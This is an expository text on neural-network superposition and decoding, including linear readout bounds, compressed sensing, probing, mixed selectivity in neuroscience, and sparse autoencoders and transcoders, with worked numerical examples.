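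Although the total grows quickly with the number of features, the overlap within each pair does not have to. Dividing the bound by the number of pairs gives an average squared dot product of about 1/m when d is much larger than m. In a layer of 1,000 units, a typical dot product can therefore be as small as about 0.03, even with a huge number of features. Many overlaps of this size can still add up to a large one.

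Less overlap between directions also doesn't guarantee a good readout. For five independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, stored in the pentagon, tied linear readouts have a total squared error of 7.5, which is worse than the error of 5 from always guessing zero. Multiplying the same readouts by 0.4 reduces the error to 3, the lowest possible for any linear readout.

### One linear readout for every combination

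Requiring a readout to work for every possible combination of active features is stricter than requiring it to work well on average. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, storing features linearly also makes them "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg and colleagues separate linear storage from linear accessibility and ask how many units are needed for accessibility. They require a single set of linear readouts to estimate every feature to within ε, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1.

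A simple construction gives an upper bound on the number of units needed. If all dot products between different directions are below ε/k, then k active features cause interference of less than k × ε/k = ε. Random directions whose entries are each +1/√m or −1/√m meet this condition with high probability if m is on the order of k² log d / ε².

For example, suppose there are a million features, at most 10 are active at once, and the error must be below 0.5, which is enough to tell 0 from 1. The formula in their proof gives about 25,800 units for a 99% chance that the random directions work. Doubling the number of features adds only about 1,100 units, but doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of units needed. In this example, the guarantee covers about 39 features per unit, which supports the idea that a layer can store far more features than it has units.

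A different arrangement cannot reduce the number of units much, because Garg and colleagues prove that any linear scheme, tied or not, needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(d/k) units. In a layer that is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair in which one feature's readout picks up more than ε/k of the other. There are so many of these pairs that at least one readout must have 2k interfering features. At least k of them push the readout in the same direction, and an input with exactly those k features active produces an error above ε. Shi and colleagues state this lower bound for a fixed ε below 0.5, a large number of features, and k at most on the order of log d.

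The lower bound also holds if features are either 0 or 1 and each readout only has to tell the two values apart with a threshold. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore doesn't remove the k² requirement. In the example with h = f1 − f2, a ReLU raised R² from 0.5 to 0.95, but the decoder still failed when both features were active. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to readouts that must be correct even in rare cases.

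### Sparse optimisation

A decoder that adapts to each input can recover the features from fewer units. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of weighted sums. Its best-known decoder, basis pursuit, finds the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed responses. A computer can solve this problem efficiently as a linear programme, whereas searching directly for the fewest active features quickly becomes impractical. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2004) uses the same kind of minimisation to recover messages from corrupted data.

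In the layer with cat, car and dog, a cat and a car at 1 each produce the same response as a car at 2.33 and a dog at 1.67. Both explanations have two active features, so counting active features does not distinguish them. Basis pursuit correctly selects the cat and the car because their total is 2, while the other total is 4. It also recovers a cat with a dog. But for a car and a dog at 1 each, it returns a cat at 0.6 and a car at 0.2, because their total is only 0.8.

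Basis pursuit fails on car and dog because their directions largely cancel. If the directions were at right angles, setting both features to 1 would produce a response pattern with a squared length of 2, but the actual pattern, (0.6, 0.2), has a squared length of 0.4. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) describes a condition called restricted isometry that rules out such cases. For every set of up to S features, whatever their values, the squared length of the response pattern must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of the squared feature values. δ_S is the smallest δ for which this holds. If δ_k + δ_2k + δ_3k is below 1 and there is no noise, basis pursuit exactly recovers every pattern with at most k active features.

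Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once m reaches a constant times k log(d/k). For k = 10 and a million features, k log(d/k) is about 115, but the constant can make the required m several times larger. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three directions at 120 degrees violate it because they sum to zero, but a decoder can still recover any single non-negative feature from them.

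Restricted isometry is a condition on whole groups of directions, and checking only pairs gives much weaker guarantees. The largest dot product between two directions in a crowded layer is at least about 1/√m, so a proof that relies on pairs alone can only cover about √m active features.

Other decoders build a sparse explanation step by step. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds the feature with the strongest readout, fits its value, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what is left, refitting all the chosen features each time. Sparse autoencoders usually replace these steps with a single linear step followed by a non-linear function. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of encoder cannot achieve optimal recovery.

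### Why k² and k do not conflict

The two widths apply to different ways of reading back the features. A linear readout uses the same weights on every input, so the weights must work for even the worst combination of active features. Basis pursuit fits all the features together on each input, so the part of the responses attributed to one feature is not also counted as evidence for another.

The k² also depends on requiring the readout to work in the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers tied linear readouts with random directions and a fixed set of active features chosen independently of them. Each active feature then contributes interference of about 1/√m, with a random sign. If all k contributions had the same sign, they would total k/√m, and keeping the total below ε would take k²/ε² units. With random signs,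 they partly cancel and total about √(k/m), so k/ε² units are enough. Keeping the interference below ε for all d features at once adds a factor of log d.

For a million features, 10 of them active, an error below 0.5 and a 99% chance of success, Vompa's formula gives about 1,530 units instead of 25,800. Some combinations of active features still cause larger errors in the narrower layer. With random directions in 1,530 dimensions, the 10 features that align best with any given inactive feature produce a total interference of about 1.1 when active together, so the readout would wrongly show the inactive feature as fully active.

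| | Decoder | Inputs covered | Accuracy | Number of units, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | fixed linear readouts | every combination of at most k features | within ε | k² log d is enough; (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary |
| Vompa | fixed tied readouts, random directions | any one combination, fixed in advance | within ε, with high probability | k log d is enough |
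| Candes and colleagues | basis pursuit | every combination of at most k features | exact without noise | k log(d/k) is enough, for random directions |

Vompa checked the calculation in simulations with 64 to 512 units, 512 to 4,096 features and 2 to 24 active at once, running 40,000 trials per setting. A refined version of the formula closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. Like the proof, these tests used random directions. A trained network's directions are not random, so applying this result or compressed sensing to a real layer requires evidence that its directions behave like random ones.

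### Noise

Real responses also contain parts that no feature in the list explains, so the equation becomes h = Wf + noise. Each readout then has an added error, v_i · noise, which grows with the size of the readout weights v_i.

Exact readouts of heavily overlapping directions therefore amplify noise. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product c, the weights that separate them perfectly multiply the noise by 1/√(1 − c²). For car and dog, with c = −0.8, the factor is 1.67. For a dot product of 0.99, it is about 7. The nearly coinciding directions in the construction by Garg and colleagues have the same problem, because their readouts need large weights.

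Vompa shows that, for tied readouts, the variances of interference and noise add up and count toward the same limit on error, so a layer with many active features can tolerate less noise. The noise permitted per unit also shrinks slowly as the number of features grows, in proportion to 1/√(log d).

Basis pursuit can allow for noise by requiring an explanation to match the responses only to within the noise level. Candes and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most a constant times the size of the noise. The constant is about 8.8 if δ_4k, the restricted isometry constant for sets of 4k features, is 0.2. No method can do fundamentally better, because even a decoder given the list of active features in advance would have an error roughly as large as the noise.

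The result extends to inputs with a few strong features and many weak ones. The weak features add an error of at most a constant times the sum of their absolute values divided by √k, where k is the number of strong features. If there are 10 strong features and 400 weak ones of size 0.01, the weak features sum to 4 and the added error is at most 1.26 times the constant. Many individually negligible features can therefore make the bound too loose to be useful, although the actual error may be much smaller.

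### Correlated features

Correlation between the features can make the same arrangement decode much better or much worse. In the example h = f1 − f2, let q be the probability that both features are active. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − q/(p(1 − p)), which is exactly 1 if the features never occur together. At p = 0.05, R² is 0.95 if the features are independent and 0.47 if f2 is active in half of the cases where f1 is active.

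Features that usually occur together do better on similar directions. If h = f1 + f2 and the features have correlation ρ, the best linear R² for each is (1 + ρ)/2, which approaches 1 as the correlation becomes perfect. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In the extreme case, where f1 and f2 are always equal, one unit can store both:

h = (f1 + f2)/√2

Dividing h by √2 gives 0.5 × f1 + 0.5 × f2, which is the correct value of both features. Half of each estimate comes from the feature being estimated, and half is interference from the other feature.

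More generally, Prieto and colleagues show that linear recovery can be exact for any number of features if their values vary in at most m independent ways. This is consistent with the limit on the sum of R² scores, which applies only to uncorrelated features. Real data usually meet the condition only approximately. The remaining variation causes ordinary interference, and a ReLU can remove some of it.

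This approach depends on features appearing in familiar combinations. If f1 appears without f2, the readout above gives 0.5 for both. In Vompa's example, "Christmas in July", a layer that treats "December" as partial evidence for "Christmas" has less evidence because the month is different. Correlation also limits where the k log d result for linear readouts applies, because the result assumes that which features are active is unrelated to how their directions are arranged. Prieto and colleagues found in small trained networks that features which often occur together can have similar directions, so their interference may not cancel as it would with random signs.

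## Reading labelled features from many units at once

Decoding is mostly algebra when the feature directions are known, but nobody knows them for a trained network or a brain. However, people can often say which inputs have a given feature, such as which photographs show a cat. With enough labelled inputs, a researcher can fit a decoder, called a probe, for that one feature without working out any of the others. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), neuroscientists used linear decoders to study what groups of brain cells represent before Alain adapted the technique to artificial networks in 2016.

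### Fitting and testing a probe

Fitting a linear probe for "contains a cat" takes five steps:

1. Label each photograph 1 if it shows a cat and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Record the response of every unit in the layer to every photograph.
3. Set some of the photographs aside for testing.
4. On the remaining photographs, find one weight per unit, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum of the responses predicts the labels as well as possible.
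5. Apply the finished probe to the test photographs and count its errors.

A common choice for step 4 is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability:

probability of a cat = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + b))

Here h is the list of responses, v is the list of weights, and b is the constant. Fitting adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

Step 5 needs new photographs because a probe with many weights can fit meaningless labels. With 1,000 units, a linear probe can almost always fit 1,000 photographs without error, even with labels chosen by coin toss, but it would be right about half the time on new photographs. The new photographs must also be independent of the old ones. If pictures of the same cat appear in both sets, a probe that has memorised that cat will score higher than it would on pictures of other cats.

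A simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher averages the responses over all photographs with a cat, averages them over all photographs without one, and subtracts. The resulting mean difference has one number per unit, so it can serve either as a list of probe weights or as an estimate of the feature's direction. It is often better at one of these jobs than the other. Take an invented layer in which cats and cars are each present (1) or absent (0):

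unit 1 = cat + car

unit 2 = car

If cats and cars occur independently, the mean difference for cat is (1, 0), which is cat's direction. Used as weights, however, (1, 0) reads only unit 1, which responds equally to a cat and to a car. A fitted probe instead has weights proportional to (1, −1), because unit 1 − unit 2 = cat. Subtracting the car requires unit 2, but anyone who examined the units one by one would discard it, because its average response is the same with and without a cat.

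The mean difference stops matching cat's direction when the labelled photographs are unbalanced. If 60% of the photographs without a cat show a car, but only 20% of those with a cat do, the mean difference is (0.6, −0.4). In general,

mean difference = cat's direction + sum over other features j of (average of j with a cat − average of j without a cat) × direction of j

The probe's weights stay proportional to (1, −1) because they still read cat perfectly. Mean differences are therefore a reasonable way to estimate a feature's direction if the researcher has balanced everything else, but fitted probes are usually better for reading its value.

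### Features that no single unit shows

Adding up weak signals from many units can also reveal a feature. Suppose that each of 100 units responds more to photographs with a cat, by 0.2 standard deviations of the unit's other variation. If that variation is normally distributed and independent across units, and half of the photographs show a cat, the best threshold on a single unit gives the right answer 54% of the time. The best threshold on the sum of all 100 units gives the right answer 84% of the time, and with 400 such units this rises to 98%. Accuracy improves because the signal grows in proportion to the number of units, while the standard deviation of the summed variation grows only with the square root of that number.

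This gain disappears quickly if the units vary together. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, a probe reading 100 units is right 62% of the time, and adding more units of the same kind never raises this above 63%. To do better, the probe needs units that share the variation but not the same cat signal, like unit 2 in the layer above, so that it can subtract the variation.

Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014) argue in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* that neuroscientists underestimated such weak signals. Influential early studies described separate regions of the visual cortex for colour and for form. However, cells in regions that mainly represent one often have a weak preference for the other. These preferences are easy to dismiss in individual cells but can be substantial across a population.

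The best-known evidence on mixed responses comes from the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and working memory. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. Single cells responded to mixtures of aspects of the task, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Rigotti and colleagues could decode an aspect of the task from the population even after removing individual cells' selectivity for it.

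A cell's average responses don't show how it responds to particular combinations of task and cue. A cell might fire slightly more in task A than in task B after eleven of twelve cues, and much less after the twelfth, so that its averages for the two tasks are equal. A weighted sum of such cells can still tell the tasks apart after most cues. No weighted sum can do so after every cue, because its averages for the two tasks must also be equal.

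### The exclusive-or problem

Responses to combinations are needed when the feature itself depends on a combination. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls at the start were either black or white (the sample cue). After a short stretch without that cue, the walls became black on one side and white on the other (the test cue), and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen at the start. The correct turn is the "exclusive or" of the two cues, because changing only one cue reverses it and changing both leaves it the same.

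The last three columns of this table show the responses of three idealised cells. The sample cell responds to a black sample, the test cell responds when black is on the left, and the combination cell responds only when both are true.

| Sample cue | Test cue | Correct turn | Sample cell | Test cell | Combination cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | black on left | left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| black | white on left | right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
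| white | black on left | right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| white | white on left | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No linear decoder can read the correct turn from the sample cell and the test cell. Whatever weights it uses, its outputs for the two "left" rows add up to the same total as its outputs for the two "right" rows, because each pair of rows contains one active sample cell and one active test cell. The outputs for "left" therefore cannot both lie above a threshold while the outputs for "right" both lie below it. Adding a cell that mixes the cues linearly, such as 0.5 × sample + 0.5 × test, doesn't help, since any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of the original two. But with the combination cell, a linear decoder works perfectly:

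left turn = 1 − sample − test + 2 × combination

Kira and colleagues found many cells like the combination cell, with the highest density in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation and spatial memory. On average, these cells were about six times as active on their preferred trial type as on the other three. Cells that signalled only the correct turn were rare. About 85% of the cells that carried information about the turn early in the decision also carried information about one or both cues.

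The combination cells seem to develop with training. Untrained mice ran through the same maze and saw the same cues but never had to choose a direction. They had far fewer mixed cells, and those cells combined the cues more additively. On an index from 0 for linear mixing to 1 for the most nonlinear, mixed cells averaged 0.54 in trained mice and 0.27 in untrained ones. Shuffling the trial labels in the trained mice's data gave about 0.20.

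A nonlinear decoder can read the correct turn from sample cells and test cells alone, by reading each cue and then combining the answers. Even so, Kira and colleagues obtained more information from mixed cells with a nonlinear decoder, although there were no more of them than of pure cells. They explain this by counting the ways to be right. If the decoder reads each cue correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the turn right when both readings are correct or both are wrong:

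probability of the correct turn = p² + (1 − p)²

If a decoder reads each of two cues correctly with probability p = 0.9, and the errors are independent, it infers the turn correctly with probability only 0.82. Mixed cells represent the turn more directly, so the decoder doesn't compound the errors from two separate readings. In simulations, however, mixed populations gave less accurate readings of the individual cues than pure populations of the same size.

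A cell that responds to the combination "black sample with black on the left" counts as mixed only if that combination isn't itself on the list of features. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, point out that researchers often choose features according to the meanings of words. For example, researchers may call a cell selective if it responds to position, although position consists of two coordinates, but mixed if it responds to position and context.

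Artificial networks trained on similar tasks also develop mixed units. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* studies a recurrent network trained to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and reports that about 22% of its units responded to both the rule and the stimulus.

### Limiting the number of units

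A probe that uses every unit can show that a layer carries a feature, but not how widely the feature is spread. *Sparse probing* tests this by limiting the probe to at most k units. The feature is concentrated if one unit predicts the label as well as 256 do, and spread over more units if the probe's score keeps rising with k.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* applied this method to seven Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It tested probes with k between 1 and 256 on more than 100 features, including parts of speech, the language of a text and the occupations of people mentioned in it. Trying every set of k units would take far too long, so the procedure first kept only the units with the largest differences in class means. For small k, an exact algorithm then found the best set among those. For larger k, the procedure repeatedly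 dropped the units with the smallest weights and refitted the probe.

The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Detecting a two-word phrase often required several units in early layers. The sum of three mixed units separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination in the data. Properties of a whole passage were concentrated in fewer units. Single units in the middle layers responded to French text, US patents and code in the programming language Go. One unit responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

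Larger models generally needed fewer units per feature, though with many exceptions. Parts of speech and two-word phrases used about the same number of units at every model size. Some features may spread across more units as a model grows. For example, a large model can have separate units for capitalised abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for "all capitals" would need several units instead of one.

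A large k, the number of units a probe uses, isn't proof of superposition. A feature may also need several units because it combines simpler features. If a layer has one unit each for "living", "female" and "plays football", a probe for living female footballers needs all three, even though each unit responds to only one feature. A small k doesn't show that only those units carry the feature either, because adding another unit with the same information wouldn't improve the probe.

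*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) repeated sparse probing on newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. It compared the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input, with the models' own units, keeping only the units' strongest responses at each position in the text. On 113 classification tasks taken from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the models' own units did at least as well as transcoder latents in all eight comparisons.

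The exceptions were two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more of them. The selected units reached an average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each unit most strongly almost never contained the phrase the unit had supposedly detected. For transcoder latents, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases tested.

Both results can be true because the phrases are rare. An AUC of 0.988 means that in 1.2% of comparisons, a randomly chosen negative example activates the unit more than the phrase does. If the negatives were typical of ordinary text and the phrase occurred once in a million words, about 12,000 other words would rank above it. Nobody could use the unit to find the phrase, despite the high AUC. This fits the result for "social security", which stood out in a sum of units but not in any single unit.

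Dedicated phrase units may become more common in networks with more units. Gemma 4 26B A4B divides its layers into many subnetworks and runs only a few of them on each word. In this model, the text that most strongly activated the selected unit contained the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### Misleading probe scores

A probe can score well by learning the task itself, even if the network does not represent the feature being probed. For example, if the responses of a language model's units reveal which word it is processing, a sufficiently flexible probe for parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb.

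In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task, which checks whether a probe is learning the labels itself instead of reading them from the model. To test a part-of-speech probe, the researcher gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be category 7. The model can't represent these categories, because the researcher invented them after training. A probe that predicts them well must have learned them word by word.

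Probes are best compared by the difference between their two accuracies. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 93% on the control task, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is much better evidence that the model represents parts of speech, despite its slightly lower accuracy. A high control score means that the probe's accuracy on the real task could have come from memorisation, not that the model lacks the feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* argues that probes limited to a few units have too little capacity to memorise much.

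Even a low-capacity probe can learn to detect the wrong property if two properties occur together in the labelled data. A probe for "politician" might detect political content in general if the only examples are names of politicians and names of other people. If the negative examples are random words instead, the probe might detect names of people. Using both people who are not politicians and political text about other things as negative examples would expose either mistake.

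Rare negatives are especially easy to miss. One unit in the Pythia experiments predicted with an F1 above 0.95 whether a word belonged to the title of a scientific paper. But fewer than half of the words that activated it were in titles. The rest were in section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen words that they hardly affected the score. It therefore helps to look at what activates a unit in a large body of ordinary text, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with phrases. Vaccari and colleagues describe the same problem in neuroscience, where a cell that looks selective may be a mixed cell that researchers haven't tested on enough variables.

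Low scores can also mislead, because a linear probe misses any feature that only a nonlinear decoder can read, such as the correct turn in a population of pure cells. In the earlier example h = f1 − f2, the linear probe's R² also could not exceed 0.5, however sparse the features were. The obvious remedy is to fit a nonlinear probe as well.

But a nonlinear probe can compute things that the network hasn't. Given only sample cells and test cells, it could learn the exclusive-or itself and predict the correct turn, even if no cell combined the cues. It is also more flexible, which makes memorisation easier, so control tasks matter more. The clearest comparison uses a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same test inputs and reports both results. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the necessary information is present, but the network may or may not have combined it.

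### Readable but not used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available. In the mouse experiment, the animals apparently failed to act on readable information. Kira and colleagues compared trials with correct and wrong turns. When they decoded the correct turn from mixed cells in the retrosplenial and visual cortex, they obtained significantly less information on wrong turns. They found no significant difference for pure cells in the same regions, so a nonlinear decoder could read the correct turn from those cells about as well on wrong turns as on correct ones.

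The pure cells carried less information about the turn to begin with, so there was less room for a drop, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two amounts were equal. Still, if the mice had based their choices mainly on a nonlinear reading of the pure cells, that reading should have become worse when they made mistakes.

The drop in the mixed cells is consistent with the mice using them, but does not show that they did. Silencing a large part of the retrosplenial cortex reduced performance to about 56% correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it silenced both pure and mixed cells. Kira and colleagues write that a direct test would have to change the activity of the mixed cells specifically.

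Researchers can test whether an artificial network uses a unit by fixing the unit's response. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* set the response of a single French unit to zero and measured how much worse each model predicted French text. In the 70-million-parameter model, this raised the prediction error by 8% on average and barely affected other kinds of text, so the model used the unit. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one French unit raised the error by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 units, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, and others may carry the same information. How well a unit identifies French text is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that unit.

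### Features without labels

Probes can only test for features that someone has labelled, and a network's own categories may not match those labels. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, a probe for verbs identified a unit that responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive verbs or some other verb forms. A probe for passive verbs identified a unit that also responds to neighbouring prepositions.

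Precision and recall can reveal a mismatch between a label and what a unit responds to. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit responds to something narrower than the label, while low precision with high recall suggests that it responds to something broader or is polysemantic. The researcher can then examine the unit's responses and try a better label. This works only if the original label is close enough for the probe to select the unit. To find features that nobody has named, researchers have to learn candidate directions from the unlabelled responses and then work out what they mean.

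## Finding unlabelled features with sparse autoencoders

Without labels, a researcher has to work out both the feature directions and the feature values from a layer's responses alone. Sparse coding searches for both at once, on the assumption that few features are active on any one input.

### The sparse coding problem

A dictionary D is a list of candidate directions. For an input with responses h, let z be the list of values by which the directions are multiplied before they are added up. Sparse coding looks for the dictionary and the values that minimise the total, over all inputs, of

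|h − Dz|² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, and the number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise doubling the directions and halving the values would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Klindt and colleagues describe the usual procedure as alternating between finding the best values for each input with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with those values fixed. They call the search for values non-convex and NP-hard (too slow to solve exactly at scale). That is true if the penalty counts active entries, but the L1 version they write down is convex when the dictionary is fixed, so any local minimum is also a global one. The difficulty comes from learning the values and the dictionary together. Tang,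 Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this joint problem as piecewise biconvex with spurious minima, so training can settle on a poor dictionary that no small change improves.

Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct. In the two-unit layer with cat (0.8, 0.6) and car (0.6, −0.8), any two directions that don't lie on the same line, such as the units' own axes, can reconstruct every response pattern perfectly. Sparsity helps to choose between these dictionaries. A photograph with the cat feature at 1 and the car feature at 0 needs values of 0.8 and 0.6 along the units' axes, a total of 1.4, but only a single value of 1 along the cat direction.

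A sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong dictionary. If many photographs show a cat and a car together, and each feature has a value of 1, the correct dictionary needs two entries totalling 2 for each photograph. A dictionary with an extra direction for "cat with car" needs only one entry of 1.41, which is the length of the two perpendicular patterns added together. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one direction per photograph reconstructs every photograph perfectly with one active entry, but none of the features have been found. The result therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the penalty.

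### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

Solving a separate optimisation problem for every input is slow. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a formula that estimates all the values in one pass. Its dictionary entries are called latents, and it works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the units' responses for each latent and adds a constant, the bias.
2. An activation rule, such as the ReLU, sets most of these numbers to zero. The rest are the latents' values.
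3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value and adds up the results, usually with another constant.
4. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latents' values.
5. Training changes the weights, biases and directions in small steps to reduce the average loss over many inputs.

Take an SAE with three latents for the layer with cat, car and dog (0, 1). Suppose that its decoder already has the correct directions, its encoder uses the same directions as weights, every bias is −0.3, and λ is 0.1. A photograph with only a cat at 1 produces the responses (0.8, 0.6), which the encoder processes as follows:

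| | Cat latent | Car latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| After adding the bias | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| After the ReLU | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

The decoder returns 0.7 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.56, 0.72). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.12² = 0.072, and the penalty is 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.1, so the loss is 0.172. With a bias of 0 for cat and −0.6 for dog, the latents would be (1, 0, 0) and the loss would be 0.1. Training on this photograph would therefore push the biases toward these values.

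Real SAEs are much larger. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 66,000 latents on layer outputs of 1,536 numbers each.

### Shrinkage and the choice of activation rule

The L1 penalty reduces the latents' values. If only one feature is active, with value f, its latent's value z has to minimise (f − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = f − λ/2, or at zero if f − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.1, a cat feature with value 1 gives a latent value of 0.95, and one with value 0.05 gives zero. Raising λ makes the latents sparser but also shrinks their values more.

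The ReLU causes a related problem because the bias that keeps a latent off also lowers its value when it is on. The dog latent above needs a bias of −0.6 to stay at zero for a cat, but the same bias reduces a dog at 1 to 0.4. Larger encoder weights can correct this at only one strength. Multiplying the dog latent's weights by 2.5 and setting its bias to −1.5 gives the correct value for a dog at 1, but zero for a dog at 0.5.

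*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the designs that try to correct such errors. Gated SAEs determine whether a latent is active separately from estimating its value. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. With thresholds of 0.7 and no biases, the cat photograph's weighted sums of 1, 0 and 0.6 become 1, 0 and 0. The jump at the threshold makes training harder because the usual way to calculate how a small change in the threshold affects the loss no longer works, so that effect has to be approximated.

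TopK replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest values for each input, so the researcher sets the sparsity directly and the values are not shrunk. But every input gets the same number of latents. In the example, k = 1 is correct for the cat, since k = 2 also keeps the dog latent at 0.6, but a photograph with both animals needs k = 2. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 100 inputs and an average of 32 latents each, it keeps the 3,200 largest values in the batch, so a crowded photograph can use more latents than an empty one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a latent's value on one photograph doesn't depend on which others are in the batch.

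Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a different error, which occurs when one feature implies another. Every dog is an animal, so an SAE with separate latents for "animal" and "dog" needs both for each photograph of a dog. It can use one fewer latent by adding the animal direction to the dog latent and leaving the animal latent at zero. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "animal" latent now responds to all animals except dogs. Researchers call this absorption. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the responses several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include the first. The smallest set has too few latents to represent every species separately, so its general latents have to respond to dogs too.

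### Transcoders

An SAE describes the responses at one place in a network. A transcoder has the same parts, but its training target is different: it receives a layer's input and has to predict the layer's output. If x is the input, the loss is

|layer(x) − prediction from x|² + λ × (sum of the latents' values)

Each latent of a transcoder has one direction that it reads from a layer's input and another that it adds to its predicted output. Researchers can use these directions to trace how features in one layer contribute to features in the next, without going through the polysemantic units in between. However, a small loss doesn't show that the transcoder computes the output in the same way as the layer, because different steps can produce the same output.

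### When only one dictionary fits

An SAE can recover the feature directions only if the responses contain enough information to identify them. Classical dictionary learning results show that they do when the features are sparse enough, and the geometry shows why. If every photograph has one active feature, the response patterns lie on lines through the origin, one for each feature, and these lines are the directions. If every photograph has two active features, the patterns lie on planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for photographs of a cat with a car meets the plane for photographs of a cat with a dog in the line for the cat feature.

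In three dimensions, the cat–car plane would also meet the plane of two unrelated features, such as dog and bird, in a line that isn't the direction of any feature. This can't happen if any four feature directions are linearly independent, which requires at least four units. In general, with k active features, any 2k directions should be independent. The same condition makes the values recoverable when the directions are known. The inputs must also cover enough combinations of features. Klindt and colleagues cite proofs that sparse coding can then identify the directions up to order and scale.

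These guarantees assume that the responses are exact sparse sums and that the search finds the best solution. According to Chen and colleagues, many earlier guarantees also assume a known number of features, and some require randomly drawn values or a particular arrangement of directions. Their own theorem needs none of these. It allows a feature to be split into several entries, each of which covers part of it, and identifies the smallest set of features that explains the data. Feature values cannot be negative, and the theorem has four further conditions:

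- Each input has at most a small, fixed number of active features.
- A feature's average value when active is not close to zero.
- Different directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the inputs with a given feature, the share that also has any other particular feature is far below 1/√d, where d is the number of features.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. With 10,000 features, 1/√d is 1%, so no other feature could appear in even 1% of the photographs that contain a cat, yet whiskers appear in most of them. The theorem also rules out only alternative dictionaries that meet the same conditions, not those whose features occur together more often.

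### From the world to readable features in three steps

All of this assumes that h = Wf. Klindt and colleagues try to derive this equation as the first step of a three-step argument that sparse coding should recover the real causes of a network's inputs.

The argument begins with identifiability theory. Suppose hidden variables, such as which objects are present, generate images through a complicated function, and a network learns to classify the images. Reizinger and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about how the images arise, a network that reaches the lowest possible classification loss has responses that are a linear function of the hidden variables. This holds even though the steps from variables to image and from image to responses are both complicated. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision network, where subtracting the responses to a ball from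 those to a pink ball and adding those to an elephant approximately gives the responses to a pink elephant.

The next step is to recover the sparse hidden variables from that linear mixture with compressed sensing. The directions are unknown, so sparse coding has to learn them too.

Finally, researchers have to check the result without knowing the true features. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier for people to interpret than a mixture of features, so higher average interpretability indicates better recovery. In one test of interpretability, people see a group of words such as "one, two, three, elephant" and pick the one that doesn't belong. When Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to the lists of numbers that represent words, accuracy on this test rose from 57% to 71%.

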